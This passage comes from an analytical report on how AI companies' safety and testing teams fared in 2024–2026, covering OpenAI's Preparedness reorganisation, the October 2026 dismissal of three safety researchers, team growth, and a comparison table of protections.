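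OpenAI has lost a group with its own head, whose only job was to judge catastrophic risk and who could take that judgement to senior managers. Jain has to do this alongside everything else in safety, under an executive who is also responsible for research. TNW's complaint that no single team now has the whole picture seems too strong if every lead reports to Jain, who can presumably combine what they know.

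The new arrangement has so far done better than its critics might have expected. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, both after the reorganisation. These are two of the clearest cases of OpenAI restraining a model, but they don't show that the reorganisation helped. The Hugging Face attack had made everyone at the company more cautious, and Preparedness staff had written the rules that their successors applied.

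TNW proposed judging the new structure by whether OpenAI announced the next pause itself or someone else discovered it. By that test, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a mixed result, since OpenAI confirmed it only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in early October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, had helped lead its work on safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. OpenAI first accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A week later the company added that the dismissals "were not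 about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers give a separate explanation for each case:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR. He says that OpenAI told him, in conversation and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, which was his job.
- Balesni was negotiating an agreement between companies to keep the written reasoning of AI models readable. He says that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed and had the support of senior people at OpenAI.
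- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She says that she asked the IT department to remove it, that the department failed to do so, and that she reported the problem within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

All three deny giving The Information the material for a September article about how hard Astra was to monitor. Korbak and colleagues also mention rumours about a shared memo to the board, and say OpenAI never raised this allegation with them.

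OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose its specific reasons for firing the safety researchers (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). An outsider can't settle the dispute without seeing the evidence. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who give them away, and it may have legal reasons for not publishing the details. The researchers may also have broken a rule without knowing it, since by their own account, policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time".

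Whoever is right, Korbak apparently had no written mandate that made clear what he could tell METR. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would have protected Korbak if he had followed them, and given OpenAI a much stronger case if he had not.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), accuses OpenAI of promising to share information with evaluators and then firing people for allegedly sharing it. The company had signed the White House accord only two days before the dismissals became public. But a promise to give evaluators information through agreed channels doesn't entitle every employee to decide what to share. The accusation would be convincing if Korbak turned out to have stayed within the rules.

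The researchers feared that OpenAI would stop working with METR, but it has not. The effect on other employees is harder to see, because there will be no public record of any concerns they now keep to themselves. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders could be next.

### Teams and budgets that grew

Google DeepMind has the best-documented growth. In August 2024 the leaders of its AGI safety and alignment team, which includes the people who test for dangerous abilities, wrote that the team had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and by another 37 per cent so far in 2024. It had therefore nearly doubled since the start of 2023 (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.9). The team didn't publish headcounts, so readers can't compare its size with that of the rest of the company.

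Specialised teams can be small even at a company known for safety. Fortune put Anthropic's Frontier Red Team at about 15 people in 2025. That December, The Verge counted nine people on the company's societal impacts team, less than half of one per cent of its more than 2,000 employees. Many other employees work on safety, so these numbers are a poor guide to Anthropic's total effort.

The largest recent growth at OpenAI followed the Hugging Face attack. The company's new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. This is similar to the fraction promised to Superalignment, though the two fractions measure different things. OpenAI seems to have provided computing power for safety more readily when a training run depended on it. A manager who refused chips to the monitoring team would now risk stopping the run, whereas refusing them to Superalignment delayed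 some research papers.

Outside the safety teams, OpenAI has also been recruiting people to build an internal audit function, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have given outside evaluators access. Most of this growth dates from the summer and autumn of 2026, when the companies were under unusual public scrutiny. Nobody can yet know how much of it will last through a year with less scrutiny.

Departures also look less damaging for the industry as a whole than for a single company. Leike left to lead safety research at Anthropic, and Scandinaro left Anthropic for Leike's former employer. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies resigned publicly within a week in February 2026. A tester whom one developer ignores can often find work at another, which gives her some bargaining power. Her move doesn't help the company she leaves, whose models still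 need testing.

### Which protections were in place

| Case | Route to the board | Public promise | Legal duty | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's ethics team, 2022 | None known | None known | None known | Lost all but one member |
| Microsoft's Ethics and Society team, 2023 | None known | General principles | None known | Microsoft closed it and kept the central office |
| Superalignment, 2024 | Sutskever's seat, until November 2023 | A fifth of computing power | None known | OpenAI withheld the chips, then closed the team |
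| Meta's human reviewers, 2025 | A privacy committee | A privacy programme | US order and EU law | Meta automated much of the work; EU decisions reportedly stayed in Ireland |
| Anthropic's implied promise to pause, 2026 | The board and the Trust | The published policy | Only to follow the current framework | Anthropic dropped it and kept existing protections |
| Preparedness, 2026 | A committee with a veto | The published framework | California law and the EU code | The work continued under other leaders |
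| The OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | The same committee | Access for evaluators | Limited protection for whistleblowers | Three people lost their jobs; METR's work continued |

No team in the table is known to have had a budget that managers couldn't cut. The record therefore provides no evidence on whether a protected budget works, which is the main thing supporters of separation would want to know.

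When their public promises became expensive to keep, OpenAI didn't deliver the computing power and Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause. But journalists could report OpenAI's shortfall only because the company had named a figure. If it had promised "substantial resources", Kahn's sources would have had no definite amount to compare with what was delivered. A precise promise makes a cut visible, which may discourage companies from making some cuts, though the public wouldn't hear about those cases.

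Legal duties seem to protect a task better than they protect the people who do it. Meta kept reviewing risks, as it had to, but replaced many of the reviewers. OpenAI needs people to apply its safety framework, but neither California law nor the EU code requires them to be on one team. California law also gives little protection to someone in Korbak's position, since an ordinary conversation with an outside evaluator doesn't obviously count as the kind of report it covers.

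Speaking out rarely saved a team, mostly because it came too late. Many people at OpenAI could not safely speak in 2024, since departing staff had to sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company changed its exit terms after the news site Vox exposed them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that June that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new committee.

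Acting in large numbers may protect staff better than procedures do, because a company can dismiss three researchers but would struggle to replace several hundred. In 2026, a petition for slower AI development drew signatures from 394 OpenAI employees, and some people in the industry credited it with that summer's training pauses.

Seven cases are far too few to measure the effect of any one protection. If 40 per cent of testing teams suffered a serious cut within three years, and reporting to the board reduced that to 20 per cent, a study would need about 80 teams with board reporting and 80 without it to have a good chance of detecting even this large effect. GovAI counts only 12 companies with a published safety framework of this kind. The seven cases are also not fully independent, since three come from OpenAI, whose former employees talk to the press more than most.

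Some of the losses may have little to do with safety. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost 12 executives that year, several of them from the commercial side, and had closed its video app, Sora. A company that reorganises every few months will reorganise its testers too. At Twitter and Microsoft, however, the ethics teams lost a much larger share of their people than the company as a whole. Reorganisation may also do more lasting harm to a test team than to a sales team, whose poor performance shows up in the next quarter's revenue. A new test team that doesn't know how the last three models failed may miss the same fault in the fourth, and the company couldn't tell from the team's report that anything was missed.
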